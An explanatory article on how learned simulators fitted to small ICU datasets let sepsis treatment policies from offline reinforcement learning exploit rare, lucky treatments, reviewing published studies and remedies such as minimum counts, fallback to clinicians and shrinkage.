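# Overfitting in Simulators Learned from Small Clinical Datasets, and the Unrealistic Treatment Policies It Produces

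## Learning treatment policies from hospital records with a learned simulator

Model-based offline reinforcement learning uses only past patient records to derive a treatment policy, a rule that chooses a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. Researchers first use the records to fit a learned simulator, which predicts what happens to a patient after a given treatment. A training program then develops the policy by trial and error on simulated patients, so training puts no real patient at risk.

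When hospital records contain few treatments and few outcomes, a simulator learned from them will make some wrong predictions. A policy can score well by taking advantage of these errors, a problem researchers call model exploitation. The resulting policies can be unrealistic, giving nearly everyone the same dose or having patients leave intensive care within hours. An obvious possible cause is overfitting, in which the simulator fits chance patterns that do not hold for new patients. A simulator can also go wrong because the records end before the hospital stay does, because sicker patients get different treatment, or because the reward is given for the wrong thing. These problems need different fixes, so researchers need to know which one they have.

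Much of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) cites World Health Organization estimates of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths, a fifth of all deaths worldwide. The modelling work mostly covers two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The records are worth learning from because clinicians vary widely in how they use these treatments.

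### One patient as a sequence of decisions

A hypothetical 66-year-old woman reaches intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. At eight in the morning, her doctors use her vital signs and blood tests to decide how much fluid to give and whether to start a vasopressor. At noon they decide again, using measurements that partly reflect the earlier treatment. A litre of fluid may restore her blood pressure in the morning but cause fluid to build up in her lungs by evening. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each such decision changes both the patient's later health and the treatment options that remain.

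Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences like this one. Its standard framework is the Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ describes the patient at time step $t$, including her age, blood pressure and laboratory values. The action $a_t$ is the treatment she gets during that step. An episode is her whole recorded course, from the first step to survival or death. A policy $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The behaviour policy is the one her doctors and their colleagues followed.

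The reward, $r_t$, is a number attached to each step. In most sepsis work it is zero until the episode ends. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, a public simulator for testing algorithms, set it to 1 for survival and 0 for death. The aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards over the episode:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 twenty steps from now counts as about 82, so a policy gains a little by ending a successful stay sooner. Choudhary and colleagues chose $\gamma = 1$ to put survival ahead of speed. With their reward, the expected return is then the probability that the patient survives.

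"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose two patients have identical measurements at noon, but one has been improving all morning and the other has been getting worse. The framework predicts the same future for both under the same treatment, unless the researchers include the trend in the state.

A reinforcement learning program can learn a board game by trial and error, but researchers may not give septic patients random doses of vasopressor to learn which ones work. They therefore work offline, using a fixed set of records without any new interaction with patients. They can estimate the value of treatments directly from the records, which is called the model-free approach, or they can first fit a simulator to the records. With a simulator, they can train a policy on as many simulated patients as computing time allows, and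 clinicians can read and criticise the complete patient courses it generates.

### The records and the grid of doses

The most common source of records is MIMIC, a family of de-identified databases from a Boston teaching hospital. MIMIC-III covers more than forty thousand intensive-care patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV is its successor. The number of sepsis stays in a study depends on the study's selection rules. Choudhary and colleagues used about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III, while Huang and colleagues assembled 35,239 stays from MIMIC-IV.

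Komorowski, Celi and colleagues set the pattern that most later studies follow in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used records from about 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, divided into four-hour steps. The window closes whether or not the patient has left the hospital, so a record can end before the stay does, which statisticians call censoring.

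Researchers have to convert nurses' charts into four-hour steps. Huang and colleagues average repeated measurements within a step. If a value is missing, they carry the last one forward for as long as it plausibly stays valid. They fill the remaining gaps by interpolation or from similar patients, and they drop any variable with more than 80 per cent of its values missing. They also convert fluids to an equivalent volume of saline and vasopressors to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. Our invented patient's state at noon therefore combines measurements with estimates.

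The follow-up note *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) calls the four-hour step "quite coarse" and describes it as a first trade-off between the availability of data and the ability to model sudden changes. A vasopressor acts within half an hour, so a single step can contain the fall in blood pressure, the drug and the recovery.

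For the actions, researchers sort each treatment into five levels: none, and four bands that each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses. Fluid counts as the total over the step and vasopressor as the highest dose reached. The AI Clinician used these bands:

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
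| 2 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible actions, known in the sepsis literature as the "5 by 5 grid". If our patient gets 500 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.1 between eight and noon, her action is the cell at fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 2. The grid loses information at the top fluid level, which includes both 600 mL and three litres. It also omits every other treatment. If she improves because of an antibiotic, the simulator may attribute the improvement to her fluid and vasopressor because it has no antibiotic action.

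### The parts of a learned simulator

At the centre is the transition model, which predicts the next state:

$$\hat p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is the estimated probability that the patient will be in state $s_{t+1}$ at the next step, given that she is in state $s_t$ now and receives action $a_t$. The hat marks the probability as an estimate, and $\theta$ stands for all the numbers that researchers fit to the records.

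The simplest way to fit it is to count. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, replicated the AI Clinician, which uses a clustering algorithm to sort patient descriptions into 750 groups and treats each group as one state. The transition model is then a table:

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$$

$C(s,a)$ is the number of times clinicians took action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times the patient then moved to state $s'$. If the records contain 40 steps in which someone in our patient's state received her combination of doses, and the next state had a recovered blood pressure in 10 of them, the estimate is 10/40, or 0.25.

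The alternative is a neural network that takes the measurements themselves as input. *Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, Wang and Xu, 2019) describes each patient by 46 features. A recurrent network, a type built for sequences, takes the recent history and the chosen action and outputs the features of the next state. A second network, the termination model, predicts whether the episode ends at this step. It also receives the step number so that it can reproduce the lengths of stay in the data. A third, the outcome model, predicts whether an ended episode counts as release from hospital or death, which determines the reward. A counting simulator needs no separate networks for this because its table includes survival and death as two extra states that no patient leaves.

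With these parts in place, a rollout of our patient's course runs as follows:

1. The rollout starts from her recorded state at eight in the morning.
2. The policy picks one of the 25 actions.
3. The transition model gives probabilities for the next state, and the program draws one at random.
4. The termination model decides whether the stay ends. If it does, the outcome model supplies survival or death, and the program records the reward.
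5. Otherwise the drawn state becomes the current one, and the process returns to step 2.

Ji and colleagues limit each rollout to 20 steps. Because of the random draws, the same patient can recover in one rollout and die in another. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so an early error carries forward.

Training adjusts the policy towards actions with higher returns. Kiani and colleagues use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return to be expected from each action in each state. In a counting simulator, a program can compute these values directly from the equation

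$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the move and the maximum assumes the best available action from then on. The policy picks the action with the largest $Q$. Nothing in the equation depends on how many patients stand behind $\hat p$: an estimate from six observations carries the same authority as one from six hundred.

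### Where such simulators are being built

Many researchers now call a learned simulator a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) traces the term to Jürgen Schmidhuber's early work on controllers with a built-in predictor. It credits a later neural version by David Ha and Schmidhuber with showing that a program could train entirely inside its own simulation. In the narrow sense used in reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned transition function plus a reward predictor.

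Medical researchers have taken up the idea quickly, but few actual systems exist. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition, which requires a tested model of how a patient or an environment changes over time. Their wider survey covers applications including medical imaging, hospital records, surgery and whole health systems. Most of the studies are retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

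*Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that simulate tumour growth under treatment, the view from a moving ultrasound probe, and the response of single cells to a drug. Two of its examples closely resemble the sepsis work. MedDreamer trains a treatment policy on a mixture of real and simulated patient courses, and a simulator for acute kidney injury supports decisions on fluid balance, diuretics and dialysis. Liu and colleagues judge the method most advanced in procedures such as ultrasound and catheter navigation. In these procedures the action is a visible movement and its effect can be seen immediately, whereas the effect of a drug may come late, be only partly recorded, and be hard to separate from the reasons for giving it.

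Research on sepsis continues with *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which presents SepsisAgent, a treatment adviser based on a large language model that uses a learned simulator. The simulator was trained on 20,092 MIMIC-IV stays with 42 variables per state. One component predicts the next state and another predicts the clinical outcome. The actions are still the 25 cells of the grid.

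### Why thousands of patients can be too few

Liu and colleagues argue that the shortage is of records that link a patient's state, the action taken, the time interval and the state that followed, rather than of patients as such. A dataset's coverage is how well it represents the combinations of state and treatment that a policy would use, and it can be low.

Ji and colleagues had 20,090 stays. With 750 states and 25 actions, their simulator has 18,750 state-action pairs. If the stays averaged 13.27 steps, as in Choudhary and colleagues' data, they would supply about 267,000 observed steps, an average of 14 per pair. For each pair, the simulator has to estimate the probabilities of 752 possible next states, counting survival and death, from those 14 or so observations. The full table has about 14 million entries.

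Even 14 overstates the data available for many actions, because clinicians choose some actions far more often than others. Ji and colleagues describe one state that occurs 632 times in the training data. Clinicians took the most common action there 161 times and another only 6 times. Twenty of the 25 cells include a vasopressor, but only 16.9 per cent of the patients in Huang and colleagues' cohort ever received one, so all the evidence for those 20 cells comes from about a sixth of the patients. Choudhary and colleagues removed states in which no action met their minimum count. A neural network reduces the problem by using data from similar patients, but its prediction for a rare combination is still an extrapolation.

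Researchers have even less usable data for evaluating a finished policy, because most evaluation methods rely on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Gottesman and colleagues report that, for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

Overfitting in the strict sense does its harm where the records include few patients in a given state who received a given treatment. Suppose three patients in our patient's state received the highest vasopressor level without any fluid, and all three lived. A simulator that fits these records closely will predict near-certain survival for her on the same treatment. But if the true chance of survival were 80 per cent, all three would still survive about half the time. Records from more patients treated this way would correct the estimate.

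More patients would not correct confounding, a misleading link between treatment and outcome caused by something else that influences both. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients, who receive fluids earlier than healthier patients but still do worse. If the state doesn't capture how ill they were, a simulator will predict that early fluids do harm, and ten times as much data would only make that estimate more precise. More data would not fix censored records or a poorly chosen reward either.

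All of these errors matter more in policy training than in an ordinary prediction model. Fan and colleagues describe a characteristic failure of planning inside a learned model, in which optimisation leads to regions where the model is "wrong but optimistic". A common countermeasure is to penalise a policy for leaving the recorded data. This addresses the case of the three lucky survivors more directly than that of the early fluids, which thousands of records may support.

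## Two sepsis simulators that produced implausible treatment

In 2019, Kiani and colleagues trained a policy inside a neural-network simulator. The policy chose the same treatment most of the time, and the simulated patients left intensive care far too soon. In 2020, Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and compared its simulated patients with real medical notes. The rebuilt system recommended large doses for a woman who was recovering well and predicted recovery for a man with fatal cancer.

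### A simulator design borrowed from video games

The first version of Kiani and colleagues' simulator, which one of them had built for a course project, used plain recurrent networks for all three parts. They thought it overfitted to noisy measurements, so they rebuilt it using a design for simulating video games from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). This design adds a variational autoencoder and a mixture density network.

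A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the patient's 46 measurements into a shorter code, here 30 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original 46 from it. Because the code has less room than the data, training should keep the patterns that many patients share and lose some of the noise. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the program draws the actual value at random from that range. Training minimises

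$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{KL}\bigl(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the recorded state and $\hat x$ the rebuilt one. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions lie from a standard bell curve, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It packs the codes closely together, so that a code slightly different from any recorded one should still decode to a plausible patient.

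Kiani and colleagues left the second term out of their final model because it often diverged during training. Without it, training can shrink the spreads towards zero, which makes the model nearly an ordinary autoencoder. Ha and Schmidhuber say the bell-curve constraint made their simulator more robust to unrealistic codes from its own prediction network. The sepsis simulator therefore lacked this safeguard, which matters most in long rollouts.

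The mixture density network deals with uncertainty about the next state. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible futures. Kiani and colleagues give the example of an oxygen reading that is equally likely to go to 10 or to −10. The best single guess is 0, which never happens. A mixture density network outputs several bell curves, each with a weight $w_k$:

$$p(z_{t+1}\mid a_t,z_t,h_t)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal N(z_{t+1};\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

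Here $z_t$ is the patient's code at step $t$, $a_t$ the treatment, and $h_t$ the recurrent network's memory of earlier steps. The simulator picks one curve according to the weights and draws the next code from it. In the oxygen example, half the simulated patients would go to about 10 and half to about −10.

Ha and Schmidhuber had already encountered model exploitation with this design. In one game, the player must dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. A setting called temperature controls how random the simulation is, and at a temperature of 0.1 the simulated monsters never fired. Policies trained at that setting survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 that random moves achieved. At a temperature of 1.15, average survival fell to 918 steps in the simulator and rose to 1,092 in the real game. Kiani and colleagues kept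 temperature as an option but report no results from varying it. They also had no equivalent of the real game in which to test the finished policy.

### How well the simulator fitted the records

The autoencoder made little difference to basic accuracy. The mean squared error of the next-state prediction was 0.1137 for the plain recurrent network and 0.1183 with the autoencoder. The termination model was right 97.1 per cent of the time without the autoencoder and 97.3 per cent with it, and the outcome model was right 86.3 and 87.1 per cent of the time. The mixture density network was used only for the state model, and its training loss is on a different scale from squared error.

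These percentages are less impressive when compared with trivial forecasts. In the AI Clinician's data the average course had 14.42 steps, so a model that always predicted "the stay continues" would be right about 93 per cent of the time. Always predicting survival may be as accurate as the outcome model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used data on 17,898 sepsis patients from the same hospital database, of whom 15,583 survived, so predicting survival for all of them would be right 87.1 per cent of the time. Kiani and colleagues don't give the survival rate in their own data, but if it was similar, their outcome model had learned little about who dies. A policy could then receive the reward for survival by ending the stay, almost regardless of treatment.

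The team also replayed real treatment by giving the simulator a patient's starting state and the doctors' actual sequence of doses, then letting it run on its own predictions. The plain recurrent network produced smooth curves that risked drifting away from the real ones. The mixture density network's measurements jumped about but usually returned to a stable value at the next step. Averaged over all rollouts, they were also closer to the recorded values than the plain network's. Where the simulated and real stays differed in length, the team filled the missing steps with zeros, so this average mixes errors in length with errors in the measurements.

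### Three rewards and their results

For the policy, Kiani and colleagues used a standard deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it under three different rewards, with these results:

| Reward | End of stay | Each step | Treatments chosen | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +15 for survival, −15 for death | nothing | clustered around one action | very short |
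| Intensity penalty | +1000 or −1000 | a deduction equal to the treatment's intensity | less extreme, still little variety | still unrealistic |
| Organ function | +15 or −15 | points for changes in SOFA score and lactate | much more realistic spread | very short |

The intensity penalty discouraged extreme doses, as intended. However, with both the autoencoder and the mixture density network in place, the policy used an even narrower range of treatments than before. Kiani and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since the penalty favours the most conservative action in every state. Because the penalty applies at every treated step, the policy can also lower its total penalty by ending the stay sooner.

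The organ-function reward comes from Raghu and colleagues. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rises as more organs fail, and lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For each step before the last, the reward is

$$r = -0.025\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0] \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{Lactate})$$

where $\Delta$ means the change since the previous step. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so no change in lactate can count for more than 2 points. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 and her lactate from 3 to 2, the step earns 0.125 + 1.523, or about 1.65. Most of that comes from the lactate. Raghu and colleagues kept these amounts small so that they would not eclipse the 15 points for survival.

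Kiani and colleagues suspect that the outcome-only policy was unrealistic because the simulator was "overfitting to a small set of interventions and their positive outcomes". This is reasonable, because a few patients who happened to survive on one treatment would have this effect. But they did not test for overfitting separately, for example by refitting the simulator to different halves of the records and checking whether the treatment the policy favoured changed. The spread of treatments improved when they changed the reward and kept the same records, which suggests that overfitting is at most part of the explanation.

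They offer a second explanation. If the reward comes only at the end of the stay, the policy has little reason to match the treatment to the patient's condition at each step, whereas rewards based on lactate and organ function make each choice matter immediately. This fits the results of Raghu and colleagues, who used the organ-function reward but trained their policy directly on the records, without a simulator. Their policy gave vasopressors sparingly, much as clinicians do. It departed from clinicians' practice for patients with SOFA scores above 15, and Raghu and colleagues think this is probably because there were few records from such patients.

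The reward is less likely to explain the short stays, since they appeared under all three reward functions. Kiani and colleagues write that this "probably indicates that our termination model is overfit". They had taken a standard precaution against overfitting by stopping each network's training once its performance on separate validation data had not improved for three rounds. If the 97 per cent accuracy holds for new patients, false endings would remove at most about 3 patients in 100 at each step, too few to make stays very short. More likely, the termination model fails on simulated states and treatments unlike those in the records, which can happen even if the network has not overfitted in the strict sense.

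### The AI Clinician's simulated patients

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician's simpler counting simulator from the published code, which differs slightly from the published description. The code covers 28 hours before the onset of sepsis and 52 hours after it. It uses 47 of the 48 variables listed in the article, leaving out the Elixhauser index, a summary of a patient's chronic illnesses.

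The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program excluded any treatment that clinicians had given fewer than five times in a given state. Ji and colleagues then picked cases where the policy was surprisingly aggressive or the predicted outcome surprisingly good. They ran five rollouts for each of two such patients and read them alongside the medical notes.

One patient was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Doctors had started fluids and a vasopressor about eight hours into her stay, and by hour 20 they had greatly reduced or stopped both. Her measurements were then mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white-cell count. Clinicians most often gave patients in this state 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram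 per minute.

Her notes suggest that this could have hurt her. Radiology found signs of fluid in her lungs around hour 12, and her doctors later gave her diuretics to remove fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. In two of the five rollouts, she left intensive care within four hours of starting the recommended treatment, and in most of the five she was still on a vasopressor when she left. Real doctors would first wean her off the drug and watch her. The simulated drug response was also wrong. In one rollout, she received 0.675 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute between hours 32 and 36, but her blood pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44.

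A year earlier, in a reply to other critics, Komorowski and colleagues had argued that the AI Clinician does not recommend treatments that clinicians almost never give. They reported that its recommendation made up more than 5 per cent of clinicians' choices in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, it made up 5 per cent or less. In the replication, clinicians had given the treatment recommended for this woman only six times in her state, one more than the minimum.

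The other patient was a man who had collapsed. His doctors ruled out a heart attack and found a large mass in his right lung, surrounded by fluid. They drained more than a litre of it through a chest tube, and he improved quickly. They gave him antibiotics and vasopressors and began to reduce the vasopressors 44 hours into the recorded course. The mass turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. Twelve days after the recorded course ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards.

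All five of the patient's rollouts ended in survival at 90 days. Two ended after four hours and another after twelve, whereas the average stay in intensive care is 3.3 days. The policy used fluids and vasopressors sparingly. Ji and colleagues thought this treatment was very unlikely to change the course of his illness, since only treatment that included aggressive chemotherapy could have saved him.

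Five rollouts are weak evidence by themselves. If patients with his measurements had an 80 per cent chance of survival, all five rollouts from an accurate simulator would still end in survival about a third of the time. Ji and colleagues also chose both patients because they were extreme, and they say that such anecdotes don't prove the model is fundamentally wrong. Komorowski and colleagues had already objected to "proof-by-example" when earlier critics presented a single patient, because outliers are to be expected. They had also stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use. The cases are more useful for identifying specific faults to look for in the rest of the data.

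### Possible causes

The most direct explanation for the surgical patient's dose is that few patients in her state had received it. All six who had received it survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. Ji and colleagues say only that high vasopressor doses "may be linked" to small samples.

The two teams suggest different causes for the early departures. Kiani and colleagues blame an overfitted termination model. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the problem to censoring, because the AI Clinician's data processing treats every record that reaches the time limit as a finished stay. A counting simulator has no separate termination network to overfit, so the first explanation doesn't automatically apply to it. Average lengths don't identify the cause either. Komorowski and colleagues found that simulated courses under the clinicians' own policy lasted 14.51 steps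 on average, almost exactly as long as the real ones.

The four-hour step may explain why simulated patients leave while on a vasopressor. The data record the highest dose in each step, so someone who came off the drug in the first hour and left in the fourth appears to have left while taking it. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, note that most sepsis studies still use four-hour steps, although nobody had established how much harm this does in practice. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in a controlled study.

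Missing information could explain much of the cancer patient's case. The state included neither his tumour nor the surgical patient's operation. Both affect treatment as well as survival, so omitting them risks confounding. The reward may also have been wrong for him, because it counts only survival and his doctors may already have been considering his comfort during the recorded stay. The study excluded some patients who had probably moved to comfort care, but only if they died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded window, and he lived longer.

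Some of the behaviour may come from arbitrary choices in training. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* tested the type of Q-network that Raghu and colleagues had used for sepsis. Changing the input variables, the time step length, the reward or even the random seed could significantly alter the learned policy. Kiani and colleagues don't report training with different seeds, so chance may explain part of the difference in results between their three rewards.

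## Why rare treatments can look best in a small dataset

For the surgical patient, the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended a treatment that six patients had received. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (91.9 per cent) who received the usual treatment. A program that searches for the highest estimate will therefore choose the rare treatment, even if the two are equally good.

Ji and colleagues trace the recommendation to these counts, because the calculation ignores sample size. A counting simulator doesn't compare survival rates directly, but the rates are enough to show how the error arises.

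### Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates

Suppose the rare treatment's true survival rate is also 91.9 per cent. The chance that six patients out of six survive is then

$$0.919^6 \approx 0.60$$

so a perfect record is more likely than not. If clinicians had tried five such treatments on six patients each, at least one would look perfect with probability $1-(1-0.60)^5$, or about 99 per cent. The rare treatment could even be much worse than the usual one. At a true survival rate of 61 per cent, six survivors out of six would still occur about one time in twenty.

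Small samples also produce unlucky results, but these don't balance the lucky ones. If two of the six patients had died, the estimated survival rate would have been 67 per cent and the program would not have chosen the treatment. As a result, the estimates for the treatments it does choose are mostly too high. The errors are also largest for rare treatments. At a true survival rate of 92 per cent, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with six patients and 2 with 161.

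James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each option's value is correct on average, with a standard deviation of one. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get zero. The same calculation for 25 options, the number of cells in the sepsis grid, gives an average shortfall of about 1.97.

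In a simulator, the treatment that looks best is selected repeatedly, because the estimated value of each treatment assumes the best-looking choice at every later step. If a treatment's estimated value in one state is too high by chance, it therefore also raises the estimated value of every earlier state from which patients can reach that state.

### The hundred rarest recommendations

Ji and colleagues checked whether the surgical patient's case was typical. For each state, they calculated how often clinicians had chosen the treatment that the policy recommended, then took the 100 states where this share was smallest. In these states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment 1.5 per cent of the time, an average of 6.4 observations per state, and the most common treatment 35.7 per cent of the time, an average of 154.5 observations. The 100 states account for 26.2 per cent of all recorded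 steps, so the problem affects far more than a few outliers.

The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of the range. Chance could produce a similar apparent preference for the drug. When the most common treatment has no vasopressor, a random choice among the other 24 treatments would include one 83 per cent of the time, and a dose in the upper half of the range 42 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the policy could only choose treatments with at least five observations in the state, and Ji and colleagues don't report how many of those included a vasopressor. Still, the policy's figures are about what one would expect if it were choosing among rare treatments largely by luck.

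Confounding by severity is a less likely explanation here, because vasopressors go to the sickest patients, and that would usually make the drug look bad. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy avoided intensive treatment, apparently for this reason. Planned operations could still be a confounder. Patients recovering from one may get a vasopressor for a few hours and then do well because they were never very ill. The simulator had no information about operations, so it could have attributed their recovery to the drug.

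### Minimum counts

The obvious remedy is to exclude treatments with too few observations. The AI Clinician did this with a cut-off of five, but the surgical patient's treatment had six observations, so it was not excluded.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a stricter cut-off in their ICU-Sepsis benchmark, raising it from 5 to 20. They also built a variant that differed only in keeping the cut-off at 5. In each simulator, they calculated the survival rate for a policy that picks treatments at random, the clinicians' policy, and the best policy the simulator allows.

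| | Cut-off of 20 | Cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, random policy | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Survival, clinicians' policy | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Survival, optimal policy | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Average steps, optimal policy | 10.99 | 24.8 |

In the records, 77 per cent of patients survived. In the variant with the lower cut-off, the optimal policy appears to save 96 per cent, which Choudhary and colleagues consider unreasonably high. They suspect the policy exploits rare treatments that happened to turn out well. Standard learning algorithms found the same opportunities. Proximal policy optimisation, for example, reached 0.95 in this variant and 0.86 in the benchmark.

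To check this explanation, they 32 times removed permitted treatments at random and recalculated each policy's results. A policy that depends on a few lucky treatments should do well in some repetitions and badly in others. Results did vary more in the variant than in the benchmark.

With the higher cut-off, the optimal policy's apparent advantage over the clinicians fell from 19 percentage points to 10. This is good evidence of overfitting in the strict sense, because both simulators used the same patients, reward and data processing. Some of the lost advantage may have been real, since a higher cut-off also removes rare treatments that work.

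Under the lower cut-off, the optimal policy kept simulated patients in intensive care for almost 25 steps, nearly twice as long as real patients stayed. Choudhary and colleagues don't discount later rewards, so a policy isn't penalised for keeping a patient in the simulator until it gets a favourable draw. Exploiting rare treatments made stays longer in this case, so it can't be a general explanation for simulated patients who leave within hours.

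A cut-off of 20 patients doesn't rule out lucky results. A treatment that is no better than the usual one still has a 19 per cent chance of a perfect record in 20 patients, and among five such treatments, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 64 per cent. With 50 patients each, these chances fall to 1.5 and 7 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues did not test the 0.88 policy on held-out patients, because they built the benchmark to compare algorithms. The 0.88 figure shouldn't be read as the survival rate that better treatment could achieve.

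Stricter cut-offs also have drawbacks. Choudhary and colleagues dropped every state in which no treatment qualified, which is partly why the benchmark has 716 states, including three for the end of the stay, while the AI Clinician had roughly 750. A policy trained this way can't recommend a treatment for patients in the dropped states. It also can't recommend a good treatment that clinicians seldom use.

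When a policy picks an excluded treatment, the simulator replaces it with a random pick from the permitted ones. Choudhary and colleagues considered making the patient die instead, but this would mostly have measured how fast an algorithm learns which treatments to avoid. Because of the replacement, the random policy does as well as the clinicians, at 0.78. This is convenient for a benchmark, but the simulator can't show the harm a reckless policy would do.

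### Falling back on the clinicians

A program can follow the clinicians wherever data are scarce, instead of deleting rare treatments. One such method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), marks every combination of state and treatment whose count is below a threshold. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that the new policy must choose each marked treatment exactly as often as the clinicians did. The policy can assign the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded treatments. In the surgical patient's state, clinicians chose the rare treatment 6 times out of 632, so with a threshold of 20 the new policy would choose it about 1 per cent of the time.

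SPIBB needs to know how often clinicians would choose each treatment, but hospital records show only what they did choose. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reports that SPIBB does much worse when researchers have to estimate these probabilities. The paper's method, Decision Points RL, recommends a change only if the treatment appears in the data a minimum number of times and its estimated return is at least as high as the clinicians' average in that state. Otherwise it defers to the doctor. This produces a short list of proposed changes that a clinician can review.

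Sharma and colleagues also point out that caution can rule out a good treatment. Suppose a well-recorded treatment leads patients into many different states, each rare. A method that treats every rare state as unreliable will reject this treatment, even if the records show that most patients did well. Decision Points RL avoids this problem by using what happened to patients between one well-recorded decision and the next.

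A low threshold admits treatments that look good by chance, but raising it leaves the policy fewer treatments to choose from and so less room to improve on doctors' decisions. No threshold corrects confounding, because a treatment that doctors reserve for healthier patients may look better than it is even with hundreds of observations.

### Shrinking the estimates

Shrinkage keeps rare treatments under consideration but moves their estimates towards a more typical value. The fewer the observations, the further the estimate moves. A simple way to do this is to add imaginary patients to each group, such as one who survived and one who died. The rare treatment's survival rate then becomes 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent, and the usual treatment's becomes 149 out of 163, or 91.4 per cent, which reverses their ranking.

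However, the reversal depends on the imaginary patients' survival rate. Adding one survivor and one death pulls the estimates towards 50 per cent, which in effect assumes that an unfamiliar treatment is probably bad. If researchers instead add ten imaginary patients with a survival rate of 92.2 per cent, the average for the two groups together, the estimated survival rate is 95.1 per cent for the rare treatment and 91.9 per cent for the usual one. Adding more such patients would narrow the gap but never close it, because an estimate above the average stays above it.

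Shrinking estimates towards the average therefore makes the predicted benefit more realistic without changing the recommendation. To change it, researchers need to start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption or require a treatment to outperform the others by a clear margin. Either approach can lead them to reject a rare treatment that really is better.

Researchers can shrink a simulator's whole transition table in the same way. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, study a program that faces a series of related problems and uses the earlier ones to improve its model of the next. The estimate is a weighted average:

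$$\hat P = \alpha P^{0} + (1-\alpha)\bar P$$

Here $\bar P$ comes from counting transitions in the current data, and $P^0$ is the average from the earlier problems. After many earlier problems, the weight is approximately

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 m + 1}$$

where $m$ is the number of observations and $\sigma$ measures how much the problems differ. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a treatment with six observations takes 94 per cent of its estimate from the earlier problems, and one with 161 takes 38 per cent.

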